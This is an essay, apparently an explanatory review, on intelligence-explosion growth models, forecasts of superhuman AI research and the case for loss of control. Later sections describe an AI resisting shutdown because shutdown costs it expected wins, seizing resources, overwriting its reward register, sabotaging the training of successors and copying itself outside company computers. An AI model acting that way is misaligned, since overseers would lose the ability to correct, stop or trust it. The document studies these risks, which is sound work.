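When p is above 1, the time to infinity is 1/[(p − 1)g], where g is the starting growth rate. For the last row this is 1/(0.2 × 0.69), or about 7.2 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. He treats the date as a sign that some factor the model leaves out must become dominant before then.

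Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. If dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate rises without limit, but A is finite at every date. To test whether a growth rule f(A) reaches infinity in a finite time, he adds up the time each small gain takes by integrating 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. If the total is finite, so is the time A takes to reach infinity. For A log A the total is infinite, and A grows as a double exponential, like the curve Kurzweil fitted to the price of computing. This growth rule might hold if each researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learned a little from one another.

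Thorstad objects to the premise because good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that keeping Moore's Law going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and they found similar patterns in agriculture and medicine. This is strong evidence that β is above zero, but the premise fails only if β is at least as large as λ. AI also differs from the industries in Bloom's study because better AI would increase the number of AI researchers, whereas better seeds do not increase the number of plant breeders.

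Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for AI in 2025. They compared past progress in three subfields of AI research with growth in the number of people publishing in each. Chan and colleagues report their central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three extend below 1, where progress would slow down.

Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so p is 1.39 and each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. They started from a doubling time of 4.5 months, their estimate for recent gains from software alone. They calculated that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 17 months of full automation, so what now takes a year would take five weeks. They assumed that r stays constant and no other bottleneck appears. In the same equation, the pace becomes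 infinite after about 19 months, so the tenfold figure comes from close to the point where the model has to fail.

The value of λ is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, when economists normally expect less than two. One possible explanation is that computing power was growing at the same time, so gains from bigger computers were attributed to researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r look too high. They also give reasons r might be too low, including that most estimates ignore improvements developers make after a model's main training.

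### Compute, data and waiting time do not block it

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power, or compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on the final training of its products and the rest on experiments. A million additional researchers sharing the same computers might spend most of their time waiting to use them. Eleven of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed mentioned compute as a possible limit, though some saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more.

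The severity of the limit depends on how large experiments must be. According to Chan and colleagues, the little data available suggest that software improvements alone cannot cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms do not remove the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, but other small experiments are poor guides to what will work in a large model. Nobody has enough data to settle which case is typical.

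Better algorithms may also need bigger computers to be useful. Hans Gundlach and his colleagues found in 2025 that past improvements in algorithms had brought larger gains at large scale than at small. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this limit with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If compute is fixed at 100 units, better algorithms can raise capability to 10,000 but no further. Cunningham and colleagues add that incentives may partly explain the 2025 finding, because developers had ever larger computers to work with and so had little reason to look for algorithms that worked especially well on small ones.

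Data is less of an obstacle in AI research than in many other fields. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet data will not keep up with even the present rate of progress. But models now learn mathematics and programming partly from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers quickly. AI systems can test many changes to AI software in the same way, whereas in biology they may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments.

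Thorstad raises a more general objection about bottlenecks, which is that improving most parts of a process helps little if one essential part doesn't improve. Suppose training a model consists of two steps that cost the same. If AI makes one step a thousand times cheaper but can't make the other any cheaper, the total cost falls by just under half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI improves the easy parts and stalls when the hard parts make up most of the cost. An explosion would then require AI to start improving the hard parts before the spurt ended.

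Equations like dA/dt = kA^p also assume that every improvement feeds back instantly, but developers have to finish a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that if it is fixed, A cannot become infinite in finite time. Suppose each cycle adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A stays finite because each cycle adds a finite amount. If feedback were instant, so that dA/dt = A², A would reach infinity in the time of a single cycle.

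The result also holds if cycles get shorter but never fall below some minimum. A blow-up requires them to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If machines do the research and take two years to double their speed, the faster machines need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. Ord thinks real cycles are very unlikely to shrink like this, because some stages, such as making a new generation of chips, take a minimum amount of time.

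A frontier training run can take three months or more, but in Chan and colleagues' calculation, the third doubling takes less than three months and the ninth takes about two weeks. Doublings could still come this quickly, because one run could deliver several at once and developers can improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch. The tenfold speed-up depends on how much progress either can deliver, and there is no direct evidence of that.

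### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress now, with no growth in human labour or compute. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They estimated that tripling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about seven points to the index. They assumed that tripling efficiency takes three times as much research effort, since both had roughly tripled each year. The acceleration therefore sustains itself only if a seven-point gain triples research effort, which means each point must raise research productivity by roughly 15 per cent.

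To estimate the actual gain, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when estimates of the benefit to programmers were not clearly above zero. A fourfold improvement over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, so they concluded that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration.

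This margin could be narrower than it looks, because the threshold would be lower if tripling research effort raised efficiency more than threefold. With r at 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would be about 8 per cent, and the loop would already pass it. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because Ho and Whitfill counted only people, while Cunningham and colleagues also counted computing power. The margin could also be wider than it looks, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a survey of technical workers by the research organisation METR, would mean only about 4 per cent a point.

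The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers have seen unpublished systems, but their employers benefit from investors' confidence, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join these companies.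 Field and colleagues had invited 182 researchers, not chosen at random, so the proportions may not hold for the field as a whole. The interviews also took place before the rapid automation that Anthropic reported in 2026.

### The process runs long enough to leave humans far behind

Growth that starts to accelerate may not keep accelerating. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits, but they do not know how much progress is possible before then. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis carries a heavy burden of proof, because it requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers a short period of rapid growth weak evidence for that, since growth often slows as it runs into limits.

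Ord lists several limits that an AI system might meet long before the ultimate physical ones. Even the best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows, and even the best neural network may make poor use of its computing power. Training data may also lack information that nobody has written down. He expects growth during an explosion to speed up as AI replaces human labour and shortens the research cycle, then settle into a faster exponential once the cycle can shrink no further, and finally level off. Where it levels off depends on which limit comes first, so the resulting system may fall far short of a perfect reasoner.

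AI might also improve quickly at some tasks but not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could become superhuman at optimising code, where a computer can check the result, and still be mediocre at work that nobody can score quickly. The quantity A in the equations would then rise sharply without producing anything that meets Chalmers's standard for AI++. But a system that is very good at improving algorithms might also discover one that learns new skills efficiently, which would quickly turn the narrow gain into a broad one.

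Progress could become hard to manage even if it fell well short of that standard. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

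## When: the dates compared

Forecasts of when machines will overtake people range from 2027 to the next century. Much of the spread exists because forecasters are predicting different events, so comparing the dates requires first identifying the event each one refers to.

### What each date is for

Vinge's range was for the arrival of the first intelligence greater than human, by any route. Kurzweil gives 2029 for a machine that passes a strict Turing test and 2045 for a singularity in which people merge with their machines.

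The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses narrower milestones. It became known for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of a rapid intelligence explosion. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on two further milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually every task, so it could automate all white-collar work.

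OpenAI is aiming for what it calls an automated AI researcher, which Kahn (2026) describes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI could reach that target and still need its human researchers, so the bar is lower than the AI Futures Project's. Chan and colleagues give a date for a third milestone, the automation of AI research projects that last months.

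Surveys usually ask about broader abilities. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a panel of experts about AGI. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers for AI Impacts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation.

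Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, has two questions on AGI. One is about a "weakly general" system, which must pass a Turing test, do well on tests of language and school mathematics, and learn a difficult Atari game. The stricter question requires a longer Turing test, programming ability, and a robot that can assemble a model car.

| Source | Event | Date or probability | Condition | Date of statement |
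|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Intelligence greater than human | 2005 to 2030 | Hardware keeps improving | 1993 |
| Kurzweil | Machine passes a strict Turing test | 2029 | Computing and brain science keep improving exponentially | 1999 |
| Kurzweil | Singularity, with people merging with machines | 2045 | The same | 2005 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science | Late 2023 |
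| AI Impacts survey | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 50% by 2116 | No major disruption to science | Late 2023 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | None stated | April 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, strict definition | 2050 (experts' median); 2047 (superforecasters' median) | AGI arrives before 2100 | April to May 2026 |
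| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 (median) | None | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 (median) | None | July 2026 |
| OpenAI, reported by Kahn | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, with no probability | September 2026 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI research projects lasting months automated | Mid-2028 | Recent trends continue | September 2026 |
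| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |

Most of the dates before 2030 are for AI that can write software, do AI research or pass a test, while most of the later ones are for AI that can do nearly everything people do. Kurzweil's 2029 is early compared with the surveys' dates. The closest comparison is the first Metaculus question, which also involves a Turing test and has a slightly earlier date.

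Both dates depend on conditions. The institute's experts gave a median chance of 80 per cent that AGI would arrive before 2100, and 2050 is their median date only if it does. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 per cent, and the chance would reach 50 per cent only for a date some years later. The AI Futures Project's date assumes that governments and companies don't deliberately slow AI down. Its members want them to, and if they do, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive well after 2027 without proving the forecast wrong.

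### Extrapolating a trend

METR provides the trend that forecasters use most. It gives software tasks to people and AI models, and records how long the people take. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, though the model may need only minutes.

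According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the 80 per cent horizon of the best models rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026, when Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview. To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster needs a doubling time and a finishing point. In 2025 METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. By April 2026 Kokotajlo thought four months was closer to the current pace. He also estimated that an automated coder would need an 80 per cent horizon of about one year of human work.

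A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 500 times four hours, or about nine doublings. Nine doublings take three years at four months each, ending in early 2029, or more than five years at seven months each, ending in mid-2031. Until April, Kokotajlo thought the required horizon was three years of work, which would add six months to the first date and nearly a year to the second. Small differences in the inputs can therefore move the forecast date by years, even with the same starting measurement.

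Kokotajlo's median, mid-2028, is earlier than either date. The project's model lets AI speed up AI research, so its forecasts need not follow a straight line on the chart. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether growth will be faster than exponential, and the answer can change the forecast enormously.

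They preferred a second method, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. An engineer who works three times as fast with AI has an uplift of 3. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they estimated how long uplift minus 1 takes to double and extrapolated that trend until uplift reached the level they expected of an automated coder. This method measures something closer to the event they wanted to date, but it often relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity.

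Evidence that progress has sped up helps decide which doubling time to use. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data that had been held back. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. That favours a doubling time nearer to four months than seven for recent years, but doesn't show how long the faster pace will last.

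### Why the newest horizons are unreliable

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50 per cent, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. The strongest models now complete most of the tasks in the original collection, so a few very long tasks largely determine their scores. In May 2026 METR estimated that Mythos Preview's 50 per cent horizon was at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

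METR has since added harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models and concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original collection, and others have no clear right answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

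These failures matter for the dates because models have improved fastest at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check their answers. Rewarding a model for choosing a good research direction is much harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Forecasts that extrapolate from a steep trend on checkable tasks may therefore give too early a date for AI that can run a research programme.

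Naam compares the benchmark with records of work inside two AI companies. At OpenAI, AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes, after he adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google the figure was about nine minutes. Estimates of the METR horizon for current models are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would not explain the whole gap.

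A 33-fold gap would take about five doublings to close, or 20 months at four months each. If horizons at work doubled as quickly as horizons on the benchmark, Naam's evidence would delay the forecasts by less than two years. But Naam claims that horizons at work grow more slowly, which would delay them further. He reports that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. This evidence covers only five months at one company, and only the work that researchers chose to give to AI.

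### How one report moved the AI Futures dates

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates often. *AI 2027* treated 2027 as the most likely year for fully autonomous coding. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian news report based on a Guardian article, the team later moved that date to the early 2030s and its date for superintelligence to 2034. In April 2026 the team moved its dates earlier. In August Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, estimated a 50 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November everyone on the team thought 2027 was likely.

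The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In September Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR investigated the company for 11 weeks and came close to finding one. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main figures. On Anthropic's own index of capability, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Staff with access to the best unreleased model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for its predecessor a few months earlier.

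METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this a less than 4 per cent chance of happening by November. The 1.7 figure was also five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*.

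They then calculated a date for the superhuman AI researcher in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", skill at choosing what to try, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI carries out gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Finally, they kept only the simulated histories from their existing model in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date in those was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because this implies slower growth than in most of the other histories.

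The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them draw on information from the same company. The simulated histories that survived the last test are also, by construction, ones to which the model had given a very low probability. If the model was wrong about the present, its forecasts may be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion, and said they had published quickly because the matter was urgent.

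Outsiders also can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Naam points out that some of Anthropic's gains came from catching up with the leading models, which is easier than moving ahead of them. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and they think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, so rising spending could explain some of the acceleration. Still, METR had far better access than any of these critics, and even the bottom of its range is a substantial speed-up.

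In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He thinks the new dates are an improvement, but that some people ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own progress and are now overreacting.

### Asking experts and the public

Surveys don't rely on one trend or one company, but their answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In the AI Impacts survey, the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 69 years earlier than the median date for machines doing every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. The respondents were experts in building AI, but few had practice in forecasting it. Their median date for every task had also moved from 2060 to 2047 in a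 single year.

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Their median was only three years earlier than the experts', so skill at forecasting does not seem to explain why other groups expect AGI so much sooner. But these records mostly come from questions about the next few months or years, and may be weak evidence of skill at dating something decades away. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

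Metaculus forecasters can revise their answers as new evidence appears, so the site's dates respond to events more quickly than a survey's do. By July 2026, around 1,800 people had answered the weaker question and around 1,900 the stricter one. The questions' published criteria prevent arguments about what counts, but they can also make a forecast depend on an incidental requirement. An AI system could take over every research job at OpenAI and still fail the stricter question because no robot could build the model car it requires.

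All the survey and Metaculus figures in the table are older than METR's report on Anthropic. Differences in what people knew when they answered therefore explain part of the gap between those figures and the AI Futures Project's forecasts, but probably not most of it, because in April Kokotajlo already expected an automated coder by mid-2028.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an episode of his podcast published on 27 November 2026, Patel (2026) asked Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent and Erdil at about 20 per cent, though at one point Erdil said between 10 and 20 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

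They disagree mainly about a software-only singularity, an intelligence explosion driven by better software while the supply of computers and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Erdil stressed that the feedback must continue through many orders of magnitude, so that something like ten years of progress happens in six months. He does not think the available evidence justifies much confidence that it will.

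Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to accelerate greatly after that, with some uncertainty. He also expects the faster research to fix AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does to learn the same thing.

Because all three steps must succeed, modest disagreements about each can produce a large one about the conclusion. Suppose one person gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, and another gives each 60 per cent. Their overall probabilities are 51 and 22 per cent, a gap close to the one between Kokotajlo and Erdil. The two men did not give these probabilities for the steps, but the example shows how people who read the evidence fairly similarly can end up on opposite sides of 50 per cent. Both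 thought their disagreement was small compared with how much governments should already do in response to a 20 per cent chance.

Patel leans towards the earlier dates. Noahpinion quotes his argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI took about three years to go from unreliable addition to solving, by his account, a Millennium Prize problem. He thinks persistence in trying many ideas leads to progress in both fields. The comparison suits work that a computer can check, but it is weaker for deciding what to investigate. METR's results on judgement suggest that public models are still poor at this, though Anthropic's unreleased models may be better.

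### Who expects it early

The common assumption that optimists expect superintelligence sooner than alignment researchers do once had some basis. In 2012, when Kurzweil was already forecasting a singularity in 2045, Muehlhauser and Salamon claimed only that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100.

By late 2026, Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027, and he feared that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. According to thezvi, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. Erdil expects events to come later than Kokotajlo does, and is much less worried about how they will turn out.

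Some optimists give early dates. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, told Shapira that he expected AGI in 2029 and superintelligence within months of it. In *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira also interviewed the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan, who expects recursive self-improvement within a year and is entirely unafraid of it. These few prominent people are not a representative sample of either group, but they show that a person's date is a poor guide to how optimistic they are.

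Kurzweil and the alignment researchers disagree less about when AI will match people than about what happens next. Kurzweil expects 16 years between human-level AI and the singularity, during which computing improves steadily and people gradually merge with their machines. Lifland and colleagues think the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats the top experts at nearly everything could take less than a year. Kurzweil's interval would give people time to adapt and, if he is right about the technology, to merge with AI, but an intelligence explosion in software would be over before anyone had built the brain implants needed to do so.

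### Why the same date is good or bad news

For someone who expects superintelligence to be benevolent, an early date means fewer people die before it can help them. Goertzel hopes it will cure ageing and end scarcity. He also fears, as Yudkowsky did in the 1990s, that humanity may destroy itself without it, so on his view a later date also gives that more time to happen.

Most alignment researchers think the benefits depend on solving alignment first, and an early date leaves less time to do that. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that one with the wrong goals would design its successors. Kahn reports that OpenAI admitted in September, 18 months before its target of March 2028, that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

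These researchers worry more about the order of events than about the dates. They would welcome superintelligence in 2027 if someone had already shown how to make it safe, but would take little comfort in a date of 2050 if nobody worked on the problem until 2049. thezvi has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. He adds that a plan that assumes 2027 and has no fallback for slower progress is not a good plan either.

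## Whether greater intelligence brings good goals

Some singularity optimists expect kindness and wisdom to come with intelligence. Most alignment researchers think a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still pursue something worthless or harmful. Nobody can yet test either view on a superintelligence, so both sides argue from theory and from the behaviour of weaker systems.

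### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which states that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include calculating the decimals of pi forever and making as many paperclips as possible.

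Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. This definition makes it easy to believe his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Changing one sign in the scoring of a chess program makes it search for the move most likely to lose instead of the move most likely to win, with equal skill. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

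Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, the man prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still plan flawlessly to move all his suffering to Tuesdays, and planning is the ability that makes a machine powerful.

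The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. It does not imply that all goals are equally likely, that anyone will build a paperclip maximiser, or that designers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they chose. It also does not imply that a superintelligence would be unpredictable, since designers who succeed in giving it a goal can expect it to pursue that goal. If they copy it from a human brain, it may inherit human motives, although Bostrom warns that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Kurzweil's hope that people will merge with their machines depends on human motives carrying over in this way.

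Someone can therefore accept the thesis and still expect good machines, because people will try to build good ones. Bostrom also claimed that a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi is probably easier to build than one with human values, and this claim matters more in practice. It looks less certain than it did in 2012, because companies now train general-purpose systems on huge amounts of human writing. These systems can discuss human values fluently, although a system can describe what people value accurately without pursuing it.

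### Instrumental convergence

Some of a machine's intermediate goals may be predictable even if nobody knows its final goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

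In *AGI-08 Talk*, given at a conference in 2008, Omohundro (2009) described a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot would try to stop anyone from turning it off, because then it could not play chess. More computing power and energy would help it play, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid harming others to get them. It would also resist changes to its goal. Omohundro compared such a change to giving a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, which would make it work against everything it used to value. Without careful design, he said, the robot would "behave like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

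The robot can have reason to resist being shut down even without a survival instinct. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if someone turns it off. If an attempt to stop the shutdown has only a 5 per cent chance of working, it still gives the robot 50 expected wins, while accepting the shutdown gives it none. Resisting is therefore the better choice unless the attempt has a downside or the robot's goal includes something besides winning.

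Bostrom generalised this as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims help to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He disliked the word "drive", since most people have good reason to fill in their tax returns but no drive to do so.

The thesis does not cover every goal or every situation. A system whose goal is to answer one question in the next minute gains little from surviving beyond that minute. An agent with capable rivals may lose more than it gains by grabbing resources. An agent might even change its own goals instead of protecting them. For example, it might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others check that it had done so, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise.

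Giving an agent a modest goal does not guarantee that it will stop using resources. Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still use resources to check its count. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure, and each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first recount raises its confidence by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gains never reach zero, so without a penalty for checking, the agent never stops. A penalty equivalent to 0.01 percentage points per recount would make it stop after two. The penalty works only if it also covers other ways of becoming more certain, such as building better counting equipment.

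Omohundro and Bostrom also disagree about how consistent an advanced agent would be. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and money driving in circles. He expected self-improving systems to remove such flaws until they behaved like the perfectly rational agents of economic theory. Bostrom replied that an agent loses little from an inconsistency that nobody exploits and may save effort by not fixing it. An agent that pursues no goal steadily has less reason to protect one. This weakens the prediction that present AI systems will protect their goals, since they often behave differently when a user rewords a request.

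### The argument for loss of control

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems that shape events. The argument that advanced AI could lead to it has five premises:

1. Intelligence does not by itself give a system good goals.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its designers intend.
3. Some systems will pursue goals in the outside world over long periods.
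4. For most such goals, it is useful to resist correction and gain resources.
5. At least one system with the wrong goals will be capable enough to do so despite human efforts to stop it.

None of these premises requires a machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. The first is the orthogonality thesis and the fourth is instrumental convergence. The third is a forecast about what people will build. The leading companies are trying to make it true because they want systems that can run research projects for months.

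Chan and colleagues describe how the fifth might come about while AI takes over AI research. As people do less of the work, they have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could sabotage the training of its successors, or copy itself outside the company's computers and form networks that are hard to shut down. They present this as a serious possibility, not a forecast. Their scenario also requires defenders, who will have capable AI of their own, to fail.

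The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If training gave systems the intended goals, instrumental convergence would be much less worrying, because systems would gather resources to do what people want, and the goals they protected would be worth keeping.

In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Nate Soares, president of MIRI, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk why he accepts the second premise. When ordinary software misbehaves, programmers can usually trace the fault to particular lines of code and fix them. Developers of modern AI instead run a process that adjusts trillions of numbers until the system performs well. They understand the process, but not why the resulting numbers produce a given behaviour, so they cannot find the faulty part and change it. Developers therefore lack one reliable way of correcting a goal, but this does not show that training usually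 produces a bad one. Farmers and dog breeders also get useful results from processes they only partly understand.

### Two ways training can fail

Reward misspecification means rewarding something other than what the designers want, as the telephone company did when it scored its program by open complaints. Omohundro's chess robot is a more extreme example. Suppose the robot stores its number of wins in a register, and its designers tell it to make that number as large as possible. It can spend an hour winning a game to add one to the register, or it can write a million there in a second. Writing the number follows the designers' instruction far better, even though it wins no games.

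Omohundro thought the solution was to define the goal by what should happen in the world. A robot whose goal is to win games has no reason to edit the register, because editing it wins no games. But trainers can only reward what their equipment records as a win, and a capable enough system may find a way to get a win recorded without winning. For harder tasks, such as writing a truthful report, the record is often just a person's opinion that the report looks good. Training on a faulty reward strengthens whatever behaviour the reward favours, though it doesn't necessarily produce a system whose goal is the reward itself.

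In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the system learns a different goal that happens to fit all the training cases. Suppose a company trains a robot to take parcels to the packing desk, and rewards it only when a parcel reaches the desk. The training warehouse has one red door, right beside the desk. A robot that aims for the desk and a robot that aims for the red door would both earn the full reward on every training run, so the rewards don't favour either goal. The company then moves the robot to a warehouse where the red door is at the opposite end from the desk. If the robot learned to aim for the door, it will still steer expertly around obstacles, but it will take every parcel to the door instead of the desk.

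The score was already right, so training in several warehouses would have helped, but better scoring would not. The company can also see the mistake as soon as the first parcel goes astray, and retrain the robot. Alignment researchers fear a case where the two goals differ only when a system has a real opportunity to escape human control. Developers can simulate that opportunity in training, but a capable system might notice the simulation, and nobody can safely test the system with a real opportunity.
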